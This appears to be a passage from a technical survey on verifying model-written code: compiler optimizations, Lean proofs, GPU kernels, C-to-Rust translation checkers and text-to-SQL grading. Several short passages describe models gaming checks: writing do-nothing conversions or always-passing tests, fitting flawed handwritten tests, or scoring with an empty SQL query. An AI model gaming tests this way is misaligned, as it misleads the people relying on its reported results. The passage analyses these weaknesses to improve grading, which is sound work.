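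| Model | Passes LLVM's tests | Valid | Valid and no slower than the human patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 25% | 68% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28% | 47% | 28% |
| GPT 5.4 | 19% | 63% | 23% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 18% | 54% | 19% |

The middle column makes cautious agents look better than they are, because a patch that never changes any code would score well on it. The agents' most common fault was writing a rule that was correct but too narrow. Their patches also contained incorrect rules on up to 7 of the 19 tasks, depending on the model, though Sonnet 4.6's had none. The human patches produced 288 invalid outputs, of which 287 were slowdowns and none was incorrect.

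LLVM's tests can also reject better code because they check for expected text. One test function adds up eight copies of the same bit in one-bit arithmetic, where the answer is always 0. An agent's version returned 0 directly and failed because the test checked for a longer sequence that counts bits. Xu and colleagues reported this, and LLVM's developers merged a fix.

Narrow rules may be easier to avoid when the model gets feedback as it works. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*, put Alive2 and a speed estimate inside the loop and had a model turn single examples into general rules. It succeeded on 90 of 102. One example, with ⊕ for exclusive or and & for bitwise and, was

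((x ⊕ 173) & 94) ⊕ 57 → (x & 94) ⊕ 53.

The general rule replaces the four constants with C₁, C₂, C₃ and C₄ and applies whenever C₄ = (C₁ & C₂) ⊕ C₃. This task is easier than PeepholeBench's in one respect, because the model doesn't have to fit the rule into LLVM's existing code.

### How dropping undecided cases changes the sample

Xu and colleagues began with 25 merged changes and removed six. They excluded changes for which Alive2 was inconclusive on more than 10% of the test cases, and changes that turned out not to be peephole optimizations in InstCombine, but the paper doesn't report how many each rule removed. The remaining tasks are skewed toward optimizations that Alive2 can check, so the scores may not carry over to code that Alive2 handles poorly.

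The effect could be large. GPT 5.4 produced a valid patch in at least one of its three attempts on 15 of the 19 tasks, or 79%. If all six missing changes were suitable tasks that Alive2 couldn't check, its success rate across all 25 would be between 60% and 84%.

Cases that Alive2 can't decide also affect the scores within the 19 tasks. If the output seems slower, Xu and colleagues count it as invalid, and if it is as fast or faster, they leave it out. The agent therefore gets neither credit for a fast rewrite that Alive2 can't prove correct nor a penalty if that rewrite is wrong. When comparing agents with human developers, they drop a test case for everyone if Alive2 is inconclusive about any agent's output. This keeps the test cases the same for all the patches, but an unusual rewrite by one agent can remove a case that the others handled well.

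### Proving rewrites of whole functions and programs

Alive2's bounded checks suit small changes to instructions, but verifying a better algorithm usually requires a proof that covers loops or recursion of any length. Ye and colleagues had an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol write such proofs in Lean, which is also a programming language. The agent had to supply a faster version f′ of a reference function f and a proof that f(x) = f′(x) for every valid x. Lean checked the proof in a fresh copy of the project, so the agent couldn't pass by editing the reference.

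One of their 189 standalone functions finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list. The reference tries both keeping and skipping each element, which can take 2ⁿ steps for a list of n elements. The agent's version works backward through the list and records the length of the longest increasing subsequence starting at each element. For [3, 1, 2], it records a length of 1 for the element 2, a length of 2 for the element 1, and a length of 1 for the element 3. The answer is the largest of these lengths, 2. This version takes about n² steps and ran over 4,000 times as fast as the reference on the test inputs.

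The two programs have no matching steps, so the agent needed a lemma to connect them. Each recursive call in the reference depends on the rest of the list and the last element kept. The lemma is that, for every combination of the two, the recursive call gives the same number as searching the table for the best entry that can follow the last element kept. Induction on the list then proves the two functions equal.

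The median speedup over all 189 functions was only 1.117×. The largest, 128,292×, came from replacing a loop that adds up numbers with a formula. Lean's natural numbers and integers have no fixed size, so such a formula avoids the overflow that broke the earlier C version.

Timing noise is also easy to mistake for a small speedup. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which timing 500 pairs of identical programs gave an average apparent speedup of 1.12×. To reduce this effect, they ran each pair nine times, alternated which version went first and compared the medians.

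For larger programs, agents first translated software from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean. The 17 programs they then optimized included command-line tools, a build system and a documentation generator. One was Gron, which processes JSON data. The agent chose which functions to rewrite and proved 92 rewrites equal to the Lean functions they replaced. In one rewrite, it used a hash set to remove duplicates from a list instead of rebuilding the list after every insertion.

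The rewritten functions ran 1.864 times as fast as before (geometric mean), but the programs containing them ran only 1.120 times as fast. A program spends only part of its time in the rewritten functions, and the agent couldn't change functions that perform input or output, such as reading files. The programs got faster in 47 of 51 test scenarios.

These proofs don't show that the optimized programs behave like the original software. The translations into Lean were only tested, and across the 40 programs that the agents translated, the Lean versions passed 88% of the hidden tests that the originals passed. If a translation has a bug, a proved optimization will preserve it. The optimized Lean programs also ran at a median of 16% of the originals' speed, so a user would gain little by switching.

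Ye and colleagues describe a way to write code that is fast only for common inputs without giving up the full proof. If a special version g agrees with f whenever a condition P holds, the new function can test P first:

h(x) = g(x) if P(x) is true, and f(x) otherwise.

The agent then has to prove only that f and g agree where P holds. For example, g might assume that a list is already sorted. Testing P takes time on every call, so the program gets faster overall only if g saves more time than the tests take.

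### Graphics-processor kernels with a PyTorch reference

A *kernel* is a small program that thousands of threads run at once on a graphics processor. Models often write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, to replace slower code in PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks. The PyTorch program is a good reference because it gives the calculation in a few lines, without specifying how threads divide the work. Graders usually compare the two on test inputs. Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found that 39.5% of the kernels one such grader had accepted were incorrect.

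*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) tried to replace these tests with proofs. It uses Rocq and VerCors, a tool that verifies parallel programs from annotations in the source code. It first has to show that the kernel stays within its memory and that threads don't interfere with each other. Testing can easily miss memory and threading faults. One kernel written by GPT-4.1 passed repeated tests even though several threads could write to the same location, which happened only when the input length wasn't a multiple of four.

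The comparison with PyTorch then takes four steps:

1. A conventional program translates the PyTorch code into Rocq, using a library of about 100 operations.
2. A model describes in Rocq what the kernel calculates and proves that this description matches the PyTorch version.
3. The model turns the description into annotations that state what each thread must write.
4. VerCors checks that the kernel satisfies the annotations.

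Rocq checks the proof in step 2, but no tool checks that the annotations in step 3 mean the same as the Rocq description. Chatterjee and colleagues compared them by hand and plan to replace the model in step 3 with a conventional translator.

The paper's ReLU example shows why this matters. ReLU returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The model proved in Rocq that this equals (x + |x|) / 2. But the paper prints the formula without the parentheses, as x + |x| / 2, in both the annotation and the kernel below it, which gives 3 instead of 2 for x = 2. This may be only a misprint, but if the real code had the same mistake, VerCors would accept it because the kernel and the annotation agree.

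Another possible problem is that most of the Rocq definitions use integers or real numbers, whereas kernels usually use floating-point numbers of limited size. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so even the correct formula fails for x = 3 × 10³⁸, because x + |x| overflows to infinity while ReLU should return x.

Requiring exact equality of floating-point results would be too strict for many kernels, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. Ye and colleagues suggest proving instead that the difference between the reference's result and the new code's result stays within a stated limit. Someone then has to choose a limit that allows harmless rounding differences but not real errors.

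Of 100 kernels written by Claude 4 Sonnet, the system proved 74 free of memory and threading faults and 14 fully equivalent to their PyTorch programs. In all 14, each thread calculates one output element on its own. The system couldn't fully verify kernels in which threads combine their results, for example to add up an array, so the share of correct kernels may be much higher than 14%.

### Refactoring and regression verification

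Refactoring changes how code is organized without changing what it does, for example by splitting a long function into shorter ones. Its purpose is better structure, so a grader needs to score structure as well as check behavior. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) names two benchmarks, SWE-Refactor and Code Taste, that combine structural criteria with running the code.

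Most functions in a refactored program have a clear counterpart in the old version. *Regression verification*, a method developed by Benny Godlin and Ofer Strichman, uses this to prove two versions of a program equivalent by checking one pair of functions at a time. It starts with functions that call no others. Once it has proved a pair equivalent, it can treat calls to either function as calls to the same unknown function, so it doesn't have to analyze their code again.

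Recursive functions call themselves, so the checker assumes that the inner calls agree and tries to prove that the outer ones do too:

```python
# old version                       # new version
def total(n):                       def total(n):
    if n <= 0:                          if n > 0:
        return 0                            return total(n - 1) + n
    return n + total(n - 1)             return 0
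```

The checker replaces both inner calls with u(n − 1), where u is an unknown function. For n ≤ 0, both versions return 0. For larger n, they return n + u(n − 1) and u(n − 1) + n, which are equal. By induction on the depth of the calls, the two versions agree on every n for which both finish. Proving that they finish requires a separate argument. The checker can handle loops the same way after rewriting them as recursive functions.

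Comparing one pair of functions at a time can raise false alarms when a refactoring moves work between functions. Suppose the old helper returns a price with tax, while the new helper returns the price without tax and its caller adds the tax. The checker would report that the helpers differ even though the complete programs behave the same. It can avoid this by replacing the calls with the helpers' code and comparing the callers, although this makes the formulas larger.

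Studies of model-written refactorings have mostly relied on tests. *From Human to Machine Refactoring* (2026) had GPT-4o, now an old model, refactor Python classes ten times each. About 80% of the classes passed all their unit tests in every run, and the study concludes that most refactorings preserved the original behavior.

In the earlier comparison by Dristi and Dwyer, 26% of the 3,538 rewrites behaved differently from the original, and for the worst of the six models about 35% did. Of all the faulty rewrites, 22% passed the existing tests, so about 1 in 18 of all rewrites had a change in behavior that the tests missed. The true number may be higher, because generated inputs can also miss differences. *DIFUZZI* (2026) automates this kind of comparison, which had taken substantial manual work to set up, and doesn't need an existing test suite.

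## Translating C to Rust with language models

An optimized or refactored program is usually in the same language as the original, so a checker can interpret both by the same rules. It can't do this for a C program and its Rust translation. Translation is still worthwhile because memory errors account for up to 70% of severe security vulnerabilities, as Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) of Intel note in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*. C lets a program write past the end of an array or use memory it has already released. Rust prevents both, except in code the programmer marks `unsafe`.

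### Why two languages are harder to compare

These functions, adapted from an example by Kim and colleagues, report whether a list contains any number twice. Each copies the list, sorts the copy and compares neighbors:

```c
bool has_duplicate(const int *list, size_t n) {
    int copy[n];
    memcpy(copy, list, n * sizeof(int));
    sort(copy, copy + n);
    for (size_t k = 1; k < n; k++)
        if (copy[k - 1] == copy[k]) return true;
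    return false;
}
```

```rust
fn has_duplicate(list: &[i32]) -> bool {
    let mut copy = list.to_vec();
    copy.sort();
    copy.windows(2).any(|pair| pair[0] == pair[1])
}
```

The two programs store the same list differently. In C, `copy` is a row of numbers, and the program keeps its length in a separate variable. In Rust, `copy` is a `Vec`, a record that holds a capacity, a length and the address of the numbers. Strings differ too, since a C string ends at the first zero byte and a Rust string stores its length. A C pointer that may be null usually becomes an `Option` in Rust. A checker that compared the memory of the two programs byte by byte would find differences even when they hold the same data.

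C programs and their Rust translations also fail differently. If an array index is too large, the C program has undefined behavior and the Rust program panics. A checker comparing the two has to accept the panic in that case but reject it wherever the C program would have returned a result.

No formal definition covers both languages either. Researchers have formally defined C and Rust separately, and the definitions describe values and memory differently. Refinement compares the behaviors of two programs, so both must be described in the same terms.

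Tools usually compare the C and Rust programs by bringing them into a common form. Some convert only the inputs and outputs, some turn the C program into Rust, and others compile both programs to LLVM IR.

### Running both programs on the same inputs

Testing needs only a way to convert data. Eniser, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the requirement in *Towards Translating Real-World Code with LLMs*. If M converts the reference's data to the candidate's format and M′ converts it back, a correct translation satisfies

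reference(s) = M′(candidate(M(s))) for every input state s.

Flourine generates random inputs for the Rust program and passes them to the original program as JSON, a text format that most languages can read and write. It runs both programs, converts the original's results back, and compares the return values and any data the function changed. A translation passes if five minutes of testing reveals no difference.

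Eniser and colleagues tried Flourine on 408 code samples, 112 from C projects and the rest from Go. The best of five models, all now old, translated 47% of the samples. A translation counts as a failure if Flourine can't convert its data types to JSON, so some of the failures may be correct translations. Flourine also doesn't support concurrency, network access or files.

Random inputs are often invalid or miss the cases that matter. In *Scalable, Validated Code Translation of Entire Projects using Large Language Models*, Zhang, David and colleagues (2025) take inputs from the original project instead. Their tool, Oxidizer, translates Go to Rust, but the idea doesn't depend on the source language. Oxidizer runs the project's unit tests and records every function's inputs and outputs. It then translates the project one fragment at a time, starting with the fragments that others depend on,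 and checks each translated function against the recordings.

Oxidizer first checks whether recorded values fit the new data types, which catches some errors before they spread. In one example, a Go list could be either missing or empty, but the model translated it to a Rust `Vec`, which can be empty but not missing. The model then couldn't translate the code that tested for a missing list, so it tested whether every element was nonzero instead. The type check rejects the `Vec` when a recording contains a missing list.

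On eight projects of up to 9,700 lines, an average of 73% of the functions matched their recordings. The recorded inputs are realistic because the original program produced them, but functions that no unit test reaches have no recordings, and rare cases that the tests skip remain unchecked.

### Bounded and symbolic comparison

*VERT* (Yang, Takashima and colleagues, 2024) compares a language model's Rust translation of a C program with a second Rust version. An ordinary compiler turns the C program into WebAssembly, a low-level instruction format that web browsers can run, and a rule-based tool called rWasm turns the WebAssembly into Rust. The result is unreadable, but it can serve as the reference for the model's readable version. VERT runs both versions on random inputs and then uses Kani for a bounded check.

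Function arguments are not recognizable in the generated code, so VERT finds them by comparing two versions of it. It starts from a sample call, such as reversing the digits of 123 to get 321. It then replaces these numbers with 456 and 654, generates the code again, and looks for the constants that changed.

This method makes the reference stricter than the original C program. C leaves signed overflow undefined, but WebAssembly addition wraps around, so the Rust generated from the WebAssembly has a defined result for every sum. VERT requires a translation to match those results without crashing, so it rejects one that panics on overflow, even though the C program allows that.

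*RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) compiles the C and Rust programs to LLVM IR and uses symbolic execution to express each output as a formula. It then represents each formula as a graph and counts the changes needed to turn one graph into the other. A count of zero means that the outputs match. Bai and Palit chose this method because it was simpler to implement than querying an SMT solver. The method compares the structure of the formulas, so it could report a difference between equivalent ones such as a × (b + c) and a × b + a × c.

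The method can still find errors that tests miss. One C function decodes the first character of a string in UTF-8, where a character can take several bytes. In the bytes C2 41, C2 marks the start of a two-byte character, but 41 can't complete it. The C function returns −1 and passes back the original byte, C2. A model's translation also returned −1 but passed back 02, a half-decoded value. The library's tests missed this error because they checked only the −1.

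Bai and Palit used four models, all now old, to translate five C codebases to Rust. For two of the codebases, they checked by hand the differences that RustAssure reported between the C and the Rust, and found that about 86% and 88% were real errors. Kim and colleagues got a very different result when they ran RustAssure on translations by a newer model.

### Refinement proofs written by agents

Kim and colleagues' tool, R2C2, also compiles both programs to LLVM IR, but it has an AI agent prove that the Rust version refines the C version. The proof needs a common way to describe the inputs and outputs, so R2C2 wraps each function in a small program called a *driver*. The driver receives an abstract value, such as the list [3, 1, 3], stores it in the form its language uses, runs the function and reads the results back as abstract values. R2C2 can then compare the two programs without reference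 to their memory layouts.

R2C2 supports five kinds of abstract value:

| Abstract value | Typical form in C | Typical form in Rust |
|---|---|---|
| List | Pointer and length, or an array | Slice or `Vec` |
| String | Characters ending in a zero byte | `&str` |
| Record | `struct` | `struct` |
| Table | Two-dimensional array | `Vec` of `Vec`s |
| File | `FILE*` | `File` |

The proof for `has_duplicate` follows both programs from start to finish:

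1. **Input.** Both drivers store the same list.
2. **Copy.** The C array and the Rust `Vec` represent the same list, although their layouts differ.
3. **Sort.** The two sort functions take different arguments, but each has a specification that says it puts the elements in order. The copies therefore still represent the same list.
4. **Loop.** At the start of each iteration, both programs are about to compare the same two neighbors. Either both stop with the same answer or both move on to the next pair.
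5. **Result.** The return values are equal, and neither function has changed the original list.

The loop step works for any number of iterations, so the proof needs no bound on that number. Kim and colleagues proved the parts common to all translations in advance, including input and output handling. For each new pair, one agent matches the arguments of the two functions, and a second agent proves the rest. If the second agent concludes that no proof exists, it proposes a counterexample, and R2C2 runs both programs on it.

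Developers don't have to trust the Rust compiler's translation into LLVM IR, because any error it introduced would be in the IR that the proof covers. This holds only if the final program is built from that same IR, which R2C2 generates with unusual settings, such as no loop unrolling. A developer who recompiles the code with other settings has to trust the whole Rust compiler.

R2C2's model of LLVM IR also leaves out undef. The tool replaces it with poison, which allows more behaviors, in the C version and with zero or null, which allow fewer, in the Rust version. Both replacements make refinement easier to prove. Kim and colleagues argue that the changes are harmless in most cases if the translation contains only safe Rust, and they found no effect on their results. A grader shouldn't rely on that argument for translations with `unsafe` code.

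### Three checkers on the same translations

Kim and colleagues had GPT-6-Sol translate 519 small C programs and then ran R2C2, VERT and RustAssure on the results:

| Checker | Validated | Reported a difference | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2C2 | 486 | 26 | 7 |
| VERT | 158 | 132 | 229 |
| RustAssure | 147 | 74 | 298 |

"Validated" means something different in each row. For R2C2 it means a proof for every valid input, for VERT it means passing random tests and a bounded check, and for RustAssure it means a match between graphs.

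The choice of checker changes GPT-6-Sol's score far more than good models are likely to differ from each other. If only validated translations count as correct, it scores 94% with R2C2, 30% with VERT and 28% with RustAssure. Leaving out the cases without a verdict raises the VERT score only to 54% and the RustAssure score only to 67%.

Most of the reported differences were false alarms. VERT gave counterexamples for 120 translations that R2C2 proved correct, and Kim and colleagues found three causes:

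| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| VERT called a function with invalid inputs | 65 |
| VERT required equality where refinement was enough | 32 |
| VERT's preparation of the code changed its behavior | 23 |

One example in the last group is replacing 64-bit floating-point numbers with 32-bit ones. All three causes lie in how the comparison was set up, not in random testing or bounded checking themselves.

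RustAssure reported differences for 68 of the proved translations. In some cases it had paired the wrong arguments, so the two programs received different inputs. In others, symbolic execution ran out of time, and RustAssure compared unfinished graphs.

This helps explain the contrast with Bai and Palit's results. Their models made many mistakes, so many of the reported differences were real. GPT-6-Sol made very few, so false alarms outnumbered real errors even at a moderate false-alarm rate. Only one of RustAssure's 74 reported differences involved a translation that Kim and colleagues confirmed to be wrong. As models improve, a checker with an unchanged false-alarm rate becomes less useful for finding errors, because a smaller share of its alarms are real.

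### The three real errors

Only three of R2C2's 26 counterexamples showed a real error. One involved the string longer than 2^32 characters mentioned earlier. The relevant code, slightly adapted, turns a string of digits into an array of numbers:

```c
int n = strlen(text);
int digits[n + 1];
for (int k = 1; k <= n; k++)
    digits[k] = text[k - 1] - '0';
```

```rust
let n = text.len() as i32;
let mut digits = vec![0; (n + 1) as usize];
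for (k, c) in text.chars().enumerate() {
    digits[k + 1] = c as i32 - '0' as i32;
}
```

For a string of length 2^32 + 3, both programs get n = 3 and create an array with four elements, numbered 0 to 3. The C loop stops at n, but the Rust loop goes through the string itself and panics when it tries to write the fourth character to `digits[4]`.

A very long string is a real counterexample only if its length wraps all the way around to a value of n that isn't negative. With three billion characters, n would be negative, and C doesn't define an array with a negative size, so any behavior from the Rust program would be acceptable. RustAssure reported a difference for this translation without giving an input.

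The other two errors occur because the C programs and their Rust translations handle failed memory allocation differently. The C programs request memory with `calloc`, which returns a null pointer on failure. One of them stores that pointer in a record and returns the record to its caller. The translations create a `Vec` with `vec!`, which panics on failure, so the Rust version of that program stops where the C version returns normally.

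Many developers would accept this difference, because `vec!` is the normal way to allocate memory in Rust and allocation rarely fails. Kim and colleagues suggest that R2C2 could assume allocation always succeeds. But, as with Alive2, R2C2 would then also approve a translation that dropped the C program's code for handling a failed allocation. That code may be important in software that has to keep running when memory is short, such as a database server.

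### R2C2's own false alarms

The other 23 counterexamples were false alarms. Twenty were the signed overflows described earlier, and in the remaining three the C program read or wrote past the end of a row in a two-dimensional array. In all 23 cases, the C compiler had given undefined behavior a definite meaning in LLVM IR.

One program creates a table with sum + 1 columns. When sum is 2,147,483,647, the addition overflows, and C allows any result. The compiled C version wraps around to −2,147,483,648, but the next instruction reads those bits as a positive number, so the program creates 2,147,483,648 columns. The compiled Rust version keeps the minus sign when it extends the number to 64 bits, then treats the result as an enormous size, so the allocation panics.

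A user can't exclude the largest value of sum, because none of R2C2's predefined restrictions sets an upper limit on a number or on the length of a string. Kim and colleagues expect that supporting arbitrary restrictions would be easy. For now, someone has to review each counterexample against the C source.

VERT and RustAssure each validated five of these 23 translations because they never tested values as extreme as 2,147,483,647, not because they handled undefined behavior correctly.

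On this evidence, between 93.6% (if only the proved translations are correct) and 99.4% (if only the three with known errors are wrong) of the translations are correct.

### Cost and reach of the proofs

For the 512 translations that received a verdict, R2C2 took an average of 23.3 minutes and cost an average of $2.91 per translation. The medians were lower, at 13 minutes and $1.09, because a few difficult programs raised the averages. The most expensive program had three nested loops, and its translation took 5.6 hours and cost $44.31.

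A model with cheaper tokens didn't always make the proofs cheaper. GPT-6.1-Sol wrote the proofs in the main experiment. Kim and colleagues also gave seven hard programs to three other models. The results for two of them and GPT-6.1-Sol were:

| Model | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 201 minutes | $40.77 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 193 minutes | $27.29 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 150 minutes | $155.65 |

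GPT-6.1-Terra has the lowest price per token, but it cost more than GPT-6.1-Sol on these programs and left one of them unfinished after six hours.

The 94% success rate applies to a narrow kind of program. The 519 programs averaged 13 lines, the longest had 154, and all but 15 came from a collection of short algorithms. Kim and colleagues chose the input restrictions for each program by hand and described only the library functions that these programs use. R2C2 doesn't support records that contain pointers to records of the same type, so it can't check linked lists. This limitation caused four of the seven failures.

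R2C2 was also tried on QOI, an image-compression library with 312 lines of C and two public functions. The proof took 12.6 hours for the function that reads an image file and 7.0 hours for the one that writes one.

QOI works with files, so its proofs also had to compare operations outside the program's memory. R2C2 records an event each time a program opens, reads or closes a file, and requires both programs to produce the same events. This is stricter than most users would want, because the proof fails if the C program reads a file in several pieces and the translation reads it all at once, even though both get the same data. R2C2 also ignores that C buffers file data before writing it.

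### Checking whole projects

Translations of whole projects are still checked mainly with tests. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, runs *TRACTOR*, one of the main efforts to automate the translation of old C code to Rust. The program aims to match the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer. A team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the results.

In *Agentic C to Rust translation*, Schesch and Ernst describe tests that the translator can't see. The tests use a translated library in place of the C library, so the translation must offer the same functions in a form that C programs can call. A translated program must print exactly the same bytes as the original.

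Schesch and Ernst developed ACTOR, in which one agent translates a project and a second tests the result against the C version. For a library, the second agent writes tests that load both versions, call the same functions with the same inputs and compare the outputs. They compared ACTOR with C2Rust, a translator that follows fixed rules and produces mostly `unsafe` code. Of the 338 test cases, 128 are different builds of one digital-signature program, SPHINCS+, so the table lists them separately.

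| System | SPHINCS+ builds passed (of 128) | Other cases passed (of 210) | Unsafe code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTOR | 128 | 197 | 50% |
| ACTOR without the second agent | 36 | 194 | 50% |
| C2Rust | 0 | 204 | 70% |

ACTOR passed the most cases, 325 against 204 for C2Rust, but its lead comes entirely from SPHINCS+. C2Rust passed slightly more of the other cases. The second agent's tests also helped almost only on SPHINCS+, where a small mistake changes the whole output, so even a simple test will detect it.

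The tests also conflict with the purpose of the translation because they require a library that C programs can call directly. Such a library has to accept C's raw pointers, which requires `unsafe` code. Schesch and Ernst give this as the main reason half of ACTOR's code is unsafe.

Intel's translator for TRACTOR, IDEAS, deals with this by keeping the unsafe code separate. It translates one function, data type or global variable at a time, beginning with those that the others depend on:

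1. A model writes a translation in safe Rust. A compiler setting rejects any `unsafe` code.
2. The model also writes a wrapper, which may be unsafe, that lets C code call the new function.
3. IDEAS replaces the C function with the wrapper and runs the project's tests on the mixture of C and Rust.
4. If a test fails, the model tries again. Otherwise IDEAS moves on to the next item.

Once everything is in Rust, IDEAS can discard the wrappers. Testing after each step shows which function introduced an error, as in Oxidizer, and the tests don't have to be translated. But the tests run the safe code and its wrapper together. If a wrapper corrects a mistake in the safe code, the mistake will reappear when the wrapper is removed, so a grader should run the tests again on the finished program.

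For data types, IDEAS also checks that converting a C value to Rust and back leaves it unchanged. The same model writes the data type, the conversions and the test. Arvinte and Cornelius warn that the model could get around the check by writing conversions that do nothing or tests that always pass.

The evaluation of IDEAS covered 80 TRACTOR projects of 150 to 3,000 lines. Giving the model test results as feedback raised the number of projects whose translations passed every test from 63 to 70 for GPT-5.4 and from 73 to 75 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some projects have only one test, so a pass can be weak evidence that the translation is correct.

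Arvinte and Cornelius describe these tests as covering only defined behavior, but Schesch and Ernst traced three of ACTOR's failures to undefined behavior in the C programs, one of which wrote past the end of an array. Such a program has no fixed behavior for a translation to match, so these failures are weak evidence of how well the translator works.

### Where the tests come from

Many C projects have few tests, but a model can write more. Arvinte and Cornelius asked Claude Mythos Preview to write tests for 68 of the TRACTOR libraries, covering every branch without causing undefined behavior. The tests covered 88% of the branches on average and cost about $13 per library. IDEAS's results were no worse when it used these tests for feedback instead of expert-written ones.

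The expected results in tests of a Rust translation should come from running the C program. Schesch and Ernst show what can happen otherwise using CRUST-Bench, a collection of 100 C projects with handwritten Rust tests. They excluded 13 projects whose tests contained errors. The translation tool ACTOR passed 56 of the remaining 87 without seeing the tests and 82 when it could use them. In 21 of the 26 projects that it passed only with the tests, the tests expected something that couldn't be worked out from the C code, so ACTOR raised its score by departing from the reference. For example, one C library prints a line break after each entry, but the Rust test required output without it.

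Without any tests, a translation can compile and still be badly wrong. Arvinte and Cornelius had IDEAS translate a command-line program based on libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git. The C code had about 112,000 lines, and translating it cost roughly $2,500. The Rust version compiled and contained no `unsafe` code, but `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately. The translation compared the addresses of two records instead of their contents, so the comparison was always false. The model had also left several file operations as empty placeholders, which the compiler accepted.

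A developer working with a model fixed these problems in eight hours, for another $6.50. The repaired program then gave exactly the right output for `git blame` on Git's own source code. This is good evidence about one command, but it leaves most of the 112,000 lines unchecked. Proofs for a program this large are still a long way off. At the rate R2C2 took for QOI, a project of this size would take about 7,000 hours. That estimate assumes running time grows in proportion to the number of lines, which was not true of the harder small programs.

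A language model can also judge translations of functions that have no usable tests. In *MATCHFIXAGENT* (Ibrahimzada, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026), agents analyzed each function and its translation, wrote and ran tests, and then gave a verdict. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, the agents reached a verdict on 99.2% of 2,219 function pairs across six combinations of languages, compared with 71.6% for earlier tools based on running code.

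The agents and the earlier tools disagreed on 27% of the pairs that both had judged. A manual review found the agents right in 61% of the disagreements, so they were wrong on at least a tenth of those pairs. The agents' verdicts are accurate enough to help a developer decide which functions to examine first, but too unreliable to count as a pass. The tests that the agents write are more useful to a grader, which can run them on both programs to confirm any difference.

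## Grading database queries written by language models

A C program is usually in use before anyone translates it to Rust, but a reference database query is often written only for grading. In *text-to-SQL*, a model receives a question in English and writes a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The model's query is the candidate, and the reference is a *gold query* that a human annotator has already written for the same question. The observable behavior is the table of results. The input domain is every database that has the same tables and columns and obeys the same rules, such as giving each customer a different ID.

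BIRD is one of the most widely used benchmarks for this task. Its public development set has 1,534 questions about 11 databases on subjects such as schools, football and health care.

### How a wrong query passes

BIRD and similar benchmarks grade by *execution accuracy*. The grader runs the model's query and a reference query on one test database, and passes the model's query if the results contain the same rows. This is differential testing with a single input, so a wrong query can pass by coincidence.

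Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, give an example in which the gold query calculates a customer's average order total. The model's query averages the prices of individual items instead. In simplified form:

```sql
-- gold query
SELECT AVG(total) FROM
  (SELECT SUM(price) AS total FROM order_line GROUP BY order_id);

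-- generated query
SELECT AVG(price) FROM order_line;
```

In the test database, each of the customer's orders contains a single item, so the average order total equals the average item price. If the customer had only one order, with items costing 10 and 20, the gold query would return 30 and the generated query would return 15.

A wrong query is more likely to match the gold query's result by chance when the database holds little data. Zeng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Taming SQL Complexity*, point out that many different wrong queries return nothing on a small database, so they all pass if the gold query also returns nothing. Zhu and Choi rewrote questions with empty answers before using them for training, because a model could otherwise earn full marks with `SELECT 1 WHERE False`, which always returns nothing.

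### Searching for a database that separates two queries

A checker can search for a database on which the queries differ. VeriEQL, a tool published in 2024, gives each table at most K rows and fills them with symbols instead of values. It then asks an SMT solver for values that make the two results differ. Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SpotIt*, explain the method with these queries:

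```sql
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 1    -- Q1
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 2    -- Q2
```

With K = 1, table R has one row, whose id is the symbol x. A `WHERE` condition can remove that row, so the formula must also record whether each result contains a row:

- Q1: (x > 1 and the result is x) or (x ≤ 1 and the result is empty)
- Q2: (x > 2 and the result is x) or (x ≤ 2 and the result is empty)

The checker joins these with "and" and adds the condition that the results differ. If x is 3 or more, both queries return x, and if x is 1 or less, both return nothing. The only solution is x = 2, where Q1 returns 2 and Q2 returns nothing. The counterexample is therefore a database with a single row whose id is 2.

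If the solver finds no solution, the checker tries K = 2, then K = 3, and so on up to a limit. The two order queries agree on every database with one item, so the checker needs K = 2 to find a difference. Because the check is bounded, a pair that passes at K = 5 could still differ on a larger database. For example, a query for customers with at least six orders and one for customers with at least seven both return nothing when the table of orders has only five rows.

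The formula must also include the database's rules. According to *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (2026), if the formula omits them, many of the generated rows could not be inserted into a real database.

SpotIt, the grading tool that Klopfenstein and colleagues built on VeriEQL, runs both queries on each counterexample in a real database system before accepting it. Between 93% and 96% of the counterexamples passed this test, depending on which AI system had written the queries. Some of the others failed because of sorting. When several rows have the same value in the sorted column, VeriEQL may order them differently from the real database, so a different row comes first.

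### Which queries an algorithm can decide

Without a limit on the number of rows, whether equivalence is decidable depends on what the queries contain. It is decidable for *conjunctive queries*, which only join tables, test values for equality and select columns. Ashok Chandra and Philip Merlin proved in 1977 that two such queries always return the same set of rows exactly when each can be mapped onto the other with its conditions and output columns preserved. Finding a mapping is NP-complete, but most queries are short. Here is an example:

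```sql
SELECT a.city FROM customers a
SELECT a.city FROM customers a JOIN customers b ON a.city = b.city
```

Mapping both a and b in the second query to a in the first turns the join condition into a.city = a.city, which is true if no city is missing. In that case, the queries return the same set of cities, but with three customers in Prague, the first returns Prague three times and the second nine times. Surajit Chaudhuri and Moshe Vardi showed in 1993 that if repeated rows count, conjunctive queries are equivalent only if they are the same apart from names and order.

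When repeated rows don't count, equivalence remains decidable if the queries also contain unions and comparisons such as `<`. It becomes undecidable if they can also subtract one result from another, for example with `EXCEPT` or `NOT EXISTS`. Such queries can test any first-order statement about the database. An algorithm that decided equivalence could compare the query for a statement with one that always returns nothing, and so determine whether some finite database makes the statement true. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can do this for every statement.

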